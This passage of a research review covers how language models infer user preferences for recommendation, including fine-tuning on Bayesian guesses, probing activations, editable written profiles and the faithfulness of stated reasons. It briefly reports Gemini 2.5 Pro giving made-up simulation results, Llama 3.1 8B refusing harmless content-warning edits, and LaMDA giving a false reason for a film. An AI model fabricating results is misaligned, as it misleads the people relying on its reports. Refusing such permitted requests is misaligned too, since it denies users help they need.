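Qiu and colleagues tried several ways of helping Gemma 2 9B choose the right flight. Asking it to think step by step gave an accuracy of 39%. Giving it thirty rounds instead of five left its accuracy at 37%, and replacing times and dollar amounts with plain numbers gave 36%. When they put the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences into the prompt, so that Gemma didn't have to infer them, it still chose the right flight only 38% of the time.

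Gemma's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it infers preferences, because it couldn't choose the best flight even when it was given the user's preferences. It had inferred something about the users, since accuracy was 48% when the researchers asked it to rate each preference from 1 to 5 and used ordinary software to calculate the best flight from the ratings. The same procedure gave 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 51% for its own recommendations.

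### The same gap with film ratings

Models also have trouble using what they infer about film viewers. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) derived four types of viewer from MovieLens and told each model how every type rates each film on average. The model then saw 50 ratings by a simulated viewer, one at a time, and had to identify the viewer's type and predict their rating of one more film. Codes replaced the titles and genres, so the task was a simple form of collaborative filtering, in which the model had to match the viewer to a type and then use that type's ratings.

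The researchers scored the models' probabilities by their distance from the exact Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. Larger models were better at identifying the type, with a distance of 61 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 45 for one with 70 billion. For the rating, however, the distance rose from 28 to 53.

Overconfidence may explain much of that rise. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one star rating gets a poor score on this measure even if that rating is the most likely. In a separate test with biased coins, the larger models pushed their predictions too far towards 0 or 1. The average error in stars, by contrast, generally fell or levelled off as the models saw more ratings. Some of a model's predictions improved modestly when it was told which type it had judged most likely.

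### Why guesses teach better than correct answers

Fine-tuning closed most of the gap on flights. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's guess at that point, which was often wrong. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round. All the training was on flights, including for the last two columns.

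| Correct choice (%) | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma, correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma, Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama, correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama, Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen, correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
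| Qwen, Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The model learns more from Bayesian guesses than from correct answers, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong, because they depend only on choices it can see. In the example above, a saver and a balanced user have both picked flight A, so their conversations look identical. Training on correct answers teaches the model to answer D for one and E for the other, with nothing in the conversations to explain the difference. The Bayesian guess is E for both, so the model can learn the rule that connects the visible choices to the guess.

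With enough data, training on correct answers should teach nearly the same rule as training on best guesses, because the most common correct answer to a given conversation is also the best guess. But with ten conversations per user, few will repeat. The main advantage of training on guesses would then be that it needs fewer examples, although the researchers report that adding more training examples brought no significant improvement.

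They also ruled out two simpler explanations with Gemma. Replacing 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones gave only 45% accuracy after five rounds, so the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did not help merely because occasional errors stopped the model from memorizing. The Assistant also did not have to start from the right assumptions about users. When its starting probabilities were the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, training on its guesses still gave 66% accuracy, above the 61% from training on correct answers.

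The flight scores may overstate the trained models' skill, because the test used new flights but the same 624 sets of preferences as the training. The other two tasks are better evidence of a general skill. The hotels differed in price, distance from the centre, rating and amenities. The shopping task used descriptions of real products, and a simulated shopper might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so training on flights gave models a good part of the skill needed for shopping. For Qwen, training on guesses had no significant advantage over training on correct answers in the shopping task.

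Untrained Gemma and Llama also learned from the shoppers' choices. Gemma rose from 46% after one round to 54% after five, and Llama from 50% to 59%, while neither had gained more than two points on flights. The way people talk about films or books is closer to product descriptions than to flight times and prices, so the flight results probably understate what these models can infer from people's choices of films or books.

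### What the training changed inside the models

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activations of the same trained models, mainly Gemma. They trained probes, which are simple formulas for estimating the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from those activations. From about the middle of the network onwards, the probes worked on both trained versions, and better on the one that had learned from guesses. Their average error was 0.25 on that version and 0.40 on the version trained on correct answers, compared with about 0.66 for treating every preference as equally likely. The probes recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

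A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user preferred, for example, cheap flights, and blended this average into the activations from other conversations. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. A model unaffected by the change would score 0.50. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77, and the version trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

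The first number shows that the encoded preferences partly determine the choice. The second is harder to interpret because the researchers chose which layers and words to alter based on what worked for the version trained on guesses. The other version may use its information in different layers or at different words.

Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test, where ordinary software chose the flight using the preferences that the probes had read out. For the version trained on guesses, the software's choice matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 86% of the time, about the same as the model's own 84%. For the version trained on correct answers, the software matched it 78% of the time and the model only 69%. So the version trained on correct answers had knowledge about the user that it didn't fully use, much like untrained Gemma with its ratings from 1 to 5.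 Training on guesses improved both the model's knowledge of the user and its use of that knowledge.

Both trained versions were insensitive to the order of the user's choices, as GPT-3.5 had been with film histories. Order should not matter here, because the simulated preferences never change.

### Real travellers

Unlike simulated users, people don't always choose according to their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their flight preferences and then, in five rounds, to choose one of three flights in line with those ratings. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The questionnaire may explain some of the mismatch, because a five-point scale lets people report strong preferences for both cheap and short flights, but not how many dollars saving an hour is worth to them.

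The Bayesian Assistant performs poorly with such users because a single choice can make it permanently rule out a set of preferences. If the balanced user in the example carelessly picked flight B, the program would permanently identify that user as the hurried one. Trained Gemma outperformed the Bayesian Assistant with the real participants, and also with simulated users who made between 10% and 60% of their choices at random or against their preferences.

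However, the comparison uses an unusually strict Bayesian program. A common alternative makes P(choice | θ) proportional to exp(β × total), so better flights are more likely to be chosen but no choice is impossible. With β = 4, the balanced user would pick A 73% of the time and B 22%, and one odd choice would make a set of preferences less probable without ruling it out. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a study of new users, updates its probabilities with a rule of this type. Qiu's trained models might not beat a Bayesian program that used such a rule.

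The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people almost from the start, but they didn't improve when given more of a person's choices. Most participants wanted cheap flights, which a model can favor without any information about the individual. When the researchers kept only simulated users whose preferences matched those a participant had stated, untrained Gemma scored about 60%, up from 37% with all simulated users.

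*Agentic-Priors* points out that before a user has made any choices, a recommender's predictions depend entirely on its prior. For a new user, a popularity baseline or collaborative filtering essentially draws that prior from other people's records. The main flight test makes such records uninformative by making all 624 users equally common, so a user who wants long, expensive flights is as likely as one who wants short, cheap ones. This design tests only what a model can infer from one person's choices, but it also penalizes the model for reasonable assumptions about travellers.

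### Newer models

The untrained models in the flight test date from 2024 and 2025, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Prompting Gemma 2 9B to think step by step helped little, but that is weak evidence about models trained to reason. None of these studies tests a 2026 reasoning model on the flight task, so the best available evidence comes from a different task.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify invented proteins from the results of experiments. The prompt listed eight kinds of protein and gave the exact probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. In a harder version, where the probabilities had no exact formula, Gemini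 2.5 Pro reported made-up simulation results until it could run code, after which it also matched the Bayesian program.

A current model that can run code should therefore have little trouble with the flight task, since checking 624 users against five choices takes a few lines. But it would first have to treat preferences as weights on the four features without a hint in the flight prompt, whereas the protein prompt explained how everything worked.

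There is no such list of possibilities for taste in films. Even for shopping, Qiu and colleagues couldn't write a Bayesian Assistant, because there were too many possible preferences to specify. The closest Filbry and colleagues came to an open-ended test was a game of twenty questions in which the answer could be any animal. Reasoning kept Gemma 4 31B's probabilities mostly consistent for about ten questions. But the researchers compared those probabilities with the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer, so the result shows that the model combined its estimates properly, but not that they were right. A film recommender also needs good estimates of, for example, how likely a fan of *Alien* is to enjoy *Solaris*.

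An assistant can also ask the user questions instead of inferring everything from choices. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash work out whether a question was worth the user's time. In the example, after the user picks A, recommending E is right half the time. Asking "Do you mind long flights?" would separate the saver from the balanced user, so the next recommendation would be certain to be right. If a correct recommendation is worth 1, the question is worth 0.5, and the assistant should ask it if the bother to the user is below 0.5.

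The researchers tested this method on an eight-feature version of the flight task and on three other kinds of task. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. The alternatives included asking questions until the model was confident enough. But the method relies on the model's own probabilities, so if the model is wrong about what a user's choices reveal, it will also be wrong about which questions are worth asking.

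## Whether written profiles explain and control recommendations

Users can't learn much about their own taste from a matrix factorization vector such as (2.0, 0.5), and they can correct it only by changing many past ratings. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing such vectors with a short written profile that users can edit to change their recommendations. They call a profile "scrutable" if it is short and clear enough for the user to review and edit directly.

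They illustrate this with an invented user who likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and dislikes *The Hangover*. According to the first profile, the user likes prison films and dislikes romantic comedies, so the system recommends *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. The user removes the line about prison and explains that they dislike drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday*.

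The proposal strictly requires recommendations to depend only on the text. If a system also keeps hidden numbers about the user, the profile describes only part of what determines the recommendations. A 2019 system by some of the same researchers had this flaw because it wrote out people's preferences as sentences but ranked films using weights that the sentences did not include.

### Four separate properties

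For the proposal to work, a profile needs four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Readable | Ask people whether they understand the text |
| True of the user | Ask the user, or check each statement against the user's history |
| Used by the model | Change or remove a statement and see whether the ranking changes |
| Effective when edited | Make an edit with a definite aim and see whether the ranking moves that way |

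A profile can be fluently written but describe the wrong person. An accurate profile may have no effect on the recommendations, and edits to a profile may always change them in the wrong direction. Using ordinary language guarantees only that people can read the profile, and only if it is short. Radlinski and colleagues point out that a longer profile can hold more information about someone's taste but takes more effort to check.

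### An early test of editing

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender of this kind for Amazon films and TripAdvisor hotels. The software picked five features that mattered to each user, such as a hotel's pool, based on how often the user's reviews mentioned them and how consistently the user rated those items. A small Llama 2 or Mistral model turned reviews that mentioned these features into a paragraph. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict a rating from the paragraph and an item's title.

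The predictions were nearly as accurate as those of matrix factorization. On films, the error (RMSE) was 0.944 stars with the Llama profiles and 0.925 with matrix factorization, and on hotels it was 0.804 and 0.786.

To test whether editing a profile changes the recommendations, Ramos and colleagues chose 200 users whose profiles did not mention a feature such as comedy. They had Mistral rewrite each profile to say the user liked the feature, then ranked 100 items with it and 100 without. The share of top-ten places that went to items with the feature rose for every feature they tried. But when they rewrote profiles to say the user disliked a feature, its share fell only slightly. They attribute this to the training data, in which the average rating was 4 out of 5 and most profiles contained only likes.

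### The same recommender, tested again

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the system from the same profiles and got almost the same accuracy, with an RMSE of 0.952 on films. They then examined the effect of edits more closely.

They started with an invented profile of someone who likes romantic comedies and wrote two edited versions. One added action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and the other named crime and mystery thrillers as the person's favourite genre. The model predicted ratings for 110 films in each of three genres.

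| Predicted rating | Romance films | Action films | Crime films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | 4.096 | 4.008 | 3.999 |
| Change after adding action | +0.186 | +0.195 | +0.204 |
| Change after making crime the favourite | +0.059 | +0.066 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised predictions, but by about the same amount for every genre. Declaring crime the favourite genre moved crime films up by an average of four places out of 330, and their number in the top 50 rose from 14 to 15. None of the differences between genres was significant.

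To see why, it helps to split each predicted rating into four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + profile effect + item effect + interaction

A predicted rating is the sum of an overall average, a profile effect that is the same for every item, an item effect that is the same for every profile, and an interaction that depends on how well the item suits the profile. Suppose the average is 4.0, a romance fan's profile adds 0.2, and a crime fan's subtracts 0.1. *Notting Hill* adds 0.3 and *Heat* subtracts 0.2. Without any interaction, the predictions for the romance fan are 4.5 and 4.0, and those for the crime fan are 4.2 and 3.7. *Notting Hill* ranks first for both people, and editing their profiles cannot change the order.

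Mamie and van den Bergh measured these parts for 25 real profiles and 24 items. The profile effect accounted for about 48% of the variation in predictions, so the model was using the profiles. The interaction accounted for only 4.1% when the model received just an item's title, and 16.1% when it also received a description.

These percentages slightly understate how personal the rankings are, because the profile effect does not change the order of any one person's list. Without it, the interaction makes up about 8% of the remaining variation with titles and 31% with descriptions. So with descriptions, different profiles could produce noticeably different rankings. But a further test on 200 users showed that these differences did not match what people liked. Each method ranked one item the user had liked among 99 the user had never rated. A score of 1 means the liked item came first, and random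 order scores 0.5.

| Method | Average position of the liked item | Ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.806 | 13.0% |
| Popularity baseline | 0.697 | 6.0% |
| Matrix factorization trained on star ratings | 0.547 | 2.0% |
| Profile and title | 0.542 | 1.5% |
| Profile, title and description | 0.510 | 1.5% |

The profile-based recommender barely beat chance, and giving it descriptions did not help. It had looked accurate earlier because that test only required it to rank items the user had chosen to rate. When Mamie and van den Bergh replaced the profile with other people's reviews of the item, leaving the model with no information about the user, its NDCG@10 on that easier test rose slightly, from 0.928 to 0.934. Its error in predicting star ratings got worse, probably because it no longer had information about how generously the user rated things.

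### Why the training may be to blame

Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the problem to training on ratings, not to the use of text. Every training example is an item that someone chose and reviewed. Fans of romantic comedies seldom review horror films, so the training data contains few examples of a profile paired with a film that doesn't match it. The model can predict most ratings well by learning which users rate generously and which items are popular with the people who choose them.

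The two forms of matrix factorization support this explanation, since neither uses text. The one trained on star ratings did about as badly as the profile model. The weighted version, which treats items a user did not choose as weak evidence of dislike, did far better. But training the profile model itself on unchosen items would be the decisive test, and Mamie and van den Bergh recommend this but did not do it.

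Mamie and van den Bergh's result also does not quite contradict the earlier one. They edited a single invented profile, whereas Ramos and colleagues averaged over 200 real ones and could have detected a much smaller effect. Edits may therefore change this model's rankings a little, but not enough for a user to rely on. Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that profiles let users steer the system, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that edits control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

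They tested a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned only to predict ratings. A chat model given a profile in its prompt has not learned to treat it as a measure of how generously the user rates, so it may respond quite differently.

### Steering a prompted model

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested such a model, Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning it. The model wrote a profile from 50 films that a MovieLens user had rated. The researchers added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic, and the model then scored 100 films, half of which contained that topic.

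The 94 topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings from *Does the Dog Die*, a website where volunteers record whether a film contains things that upset people. Content warnings are a good test because a written profile can include the fact that someone can't bear to watch an animal die, which ratings rarely reveal.

The measure was the share of pairs in which a film with the topic ranked above a film without it. With 50 films of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs. An effective request for more of a topic should raise this share, and a request for less should lower it.

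| Change in the share of pairs | More of the topic | Less of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| All 94 topics | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| All topics, with the answer added to each film's description | +0.130 | −0.168 |
| All topics, ranked by comparing text vectors | +0.064 | +0.047 |

Edits to a profile can steer a prompted model, but only weakly. Requests for more of a topic worked in the intended direction for 89 of the 94 topics, and requests for less did so for 76. On average, a request for less reversed the order of about 67 pairs out of 2,500. A request for fewer films in which a dog dies reversed about three.

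One reason is that the model often did not know which films contained the topic. When Zhou and colleagues added this information to the descriptions, requests to avoid films with certain content warnings became about ten times as effective. A more knowledgeable model would probably do better than Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. But a system that has a reliable label for each film can remove the unwanted ones with an ordinary filter, which is safer for someone who needs to avoid a subject.

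A recommender that ranks films by how similar their text vectors are to the profile's vector can respond to an edit by doing the opposite of what the user wanted. Adding "does not want to see horror movies" to the profile makes its vector more similar to those of horror films, so the user gets more of them.

Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence (+0.059 and −0.038), perhaps because it removed statements that conflicted with the request. Stronger wording also helped, especially when asking for less. The edits did little damage to the rest of the profile. When the film the user watched next was ranked only against films that matched it in containing or lacking the topic, it usually moved by about one place or less out of 50. It dropped by about three places when the user asked for more of a topic it contained. But it had ranked only around 20th before the edit, and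 chance would put it between 25th and 26th, so the ranking held little information about the user's taste to lose.

Zhou and colleagues used the same ten users for every topic, so their 940 cases in each direction are less independent than their significance tests assume. They also left out 53 content warnings because the model often refused or badly misunderstood the requests, especially those about prejudice, graphic images or mental health. A system like this might therefore reject edits from people with a serious reason to avoid those subjects.

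### Whether the stated reasons matter

A recommender can also give a reason for each suggestion, but the reason can sound right without being true. Radlinski and colleagues asked LaMDA, an early Google language model, for films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning. It suggested *Se7en*, "where the killer is revealed from the beginning". The killer appears much later, and the model had repeated the request as though it described the film.

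A reason can also be true but have no effect on the recommendation. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this separately from whether the user's history supports the reason. In its example, a user has praised some headphones as comfortable, complained about the battery in some earbuds, and praised a headset's microphone. A model cites the headphone review to conclude that this person prefers comfort, and the earbud review to conclude that they avoid short battery life. It then uses only these two claims and the cited reviews to recommend a comfortable headset with a long-lasting battery.

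To test whether the comfort claim depends on the headphone review, the researchers hide that review and measure how much less likely the model is to make the claim. They then hide the microphone review instead. If the claim comes from the headphone review, hiding that review should have the larger effect.

To test whether the claim affects the recommendation, they delete the claim but keep the headphone review. If the model was using the claim, the right headset's lead over its closest rival should shrink. The table shows how often each test gave the expected result, which would happen about half the time by chance.

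| | Groceries | Tools | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim depends on the cited review, ordinary training | 51.9% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| The same, with the tests built into training | 76.8% | 73.9% | 67.4% |
| Claim helps the right item, ordinary training | 53.2% | 52.7% | 51.8% |
| The same, with the tests built into training | 82.1% | 80.3% | 72.6% |

With ordinary training, the model produced neat claims with citations, but the citations had hardly any connection to the claims, and the claims hardly affected the ranking. A user who deleted one of these claims would have been about as likely to move the recommended item up the ranking as down.

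Rewarding the model for passing the tests made a large difference, as expected, since the same tests were used for training and evaluation. Even a tiny change in the right direction counts as a pass. The second test is strict in one respect, though, because the cited review stays in the prompt and may already contain everything the claim says. Neither test checks whether the claim is true. If the headphones were a gift, the comfort claim could pass both tests and still be wrong about the user.

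The exact figures may not be final. According to the caption of the main accuracy table, the best results will be highlighted "after all experiments are completed". The model is also a trained recommender, so a prompted chat model could do better or worse.

### Two good arguments from one history

Checking a reason against the user's history does not show that the recommendation is right either. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, gave a capable language model Netflix users' viewing histories, each with a row of titles that the user had seen on their home page. They told the model to argue that the user would play something from the row, and separately that the user would skip the whole row.

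They then discarded every pair in which either argument misdescribed a title or invented something about the user, which left 960 of the 1,246 pairs. In one of these, the argument for playing was that the user had recently watched light-hearted, inspiring films. The argument for skipping was that, over a longer period, the user had preferred intense, emotional dramas. Both descriptions were accurate, and the user skipped the row.

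A factual, persuasive explanation is therefore very weak evidence that a recommendation suits someone, because an equally good explanation is usually available for the opposite prediction. The researchers told the model which side to take, so the result does not show that it would have changed its prediction without being told to. A person could probably write two such arguments as well.

Requiring Llama 3.1 8B to cite specific evidence from the user's history increased its bias toward predicting "play". Although the test cases were balanced, the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip" when it simply gave an answer, and 24 times as often when it had to cite evidence. The evidence requirement also lowered its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to "play" and "skip", by 26%.

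Training on users' actual behavior raised the score by up to 32%, enough to match Netflix's existing evaluation model. Ziabari and colleagues say the explanations have a further benefit, which is to reveal which parts of the history drove each prediction. The accuracy results give little support for that claim, because a version trained to give only the answer improved by 31%, so the model could predict almost as well without writing any reasons. A better check would be to delete the evidence an explanation cites, as in the headphone test, and see whether the prediction changes.

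### Whether people recognise themselves

Users are the best judges of whether their profiles are true, but researchers often ask someone else. Ramos and colleagues had five master's students read other people's profiles, 50 for films and 50 for hotels. The students rated over 90% of the profiles fluent and nearly 90% relevant to the users' reviews, but only about three quarters concise. These ratings show that the profiles were readable and roughly matched the reviews, but not whether the users would have agreed with them.

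In the music study mentioned earlier, *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, the participants were all employees of the streaming service Deezer. Each rated twelve profiles of themselves mixed with five of other people, and they generally rated their own higher. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because a profile that only named someone's favourite genre would often be rated above a stranger's profile.

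Ratings of the profiles depended on which model wrote them, but the length of the listening period, from 30 days to a year, made no detectable difference. All three models saw the same songs, so people were partly responding to how the profiles were written. Listeners with narrow tastes were easier to describe. Profiles based on a lot of rap got lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for the listener's age and usual genres.

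In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, generating descriptions of people's interests on a large Google video platform. They report that surveyed users were highly satisfied with the descriptions' accuracy, and that using the descriptions to find videos increased viewers' satisfaction and exploration in live trials. These benefits came from the system writing better profiles rather than from users correcting them.

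People's approval is also limited evidence. According to *GISTBench* (2026), earlier user studies found that people considered model-written explanations plausible and useful but often couldn't tell when one was made up. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a more detailed check, in which a second model extracts every claim a response makes about the user and compares it with both the facts the assistant was given and the user's actual attributes. This can catch claims that are true but unsupported, such as a correct guess that a user lives in a small flat when they have mentioned only their job.

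### When useful and true come apart

Arustashvili and Balog point out that researchers usually judge written profiles by how well they work for recommendation. The weak link noted earlier in the music study suggests that this is a poor substitute for asking the user.

There are good reasons why a listener's approval of a profile might be only weakly linked to its usefulness for recommendation. A listener may reject a profile because of its tone, or because it mentions music they are embarrassed to like, though neither makes it less useful for prediction. A profile that says someone "enjoys a wide range of popular music" may seem accurate to the listener but give a recommender almost no useful information.

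Training can widen the gap between a profile's accuracy and its usefulness for prediction. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing profiles that help predict the next item a user buys or reviews. One part of the reward depends on how close the profile's vector is to the item's vector, and another on whether the model can pick the item from a list after reading the profile. They chose this approach because no single correct profile exists to train on. But it means that a statement earns a reward only if it improves the prediction, whether or not it is true.

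The conflict is greater when people edit their profiles. Someone who mostly watches crime series might write that they want to watch more documentaries. Radlinski and colleagues consider the ability to make such edits an advantage of written profiles, because past behaviour doesn't show what a person would like to change. But the edit would probably lower the score in a test based on recorded choices, since the next thing this person watched was likely another crime series.

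It is also unclear whether people would edit their profiles well. Radlinski and colleagues mention that users of early text-filtering systems could edit their profiles but failed to improve their results. Those profiles consisted of keywords, and full sentences may be easier to correct. The editing experiments described here cannot settle this, because researchers or a language model wrote all the edits. A better test would let people correct their own profiles and then rate new recommendations from both versions without knowing which version produced them.
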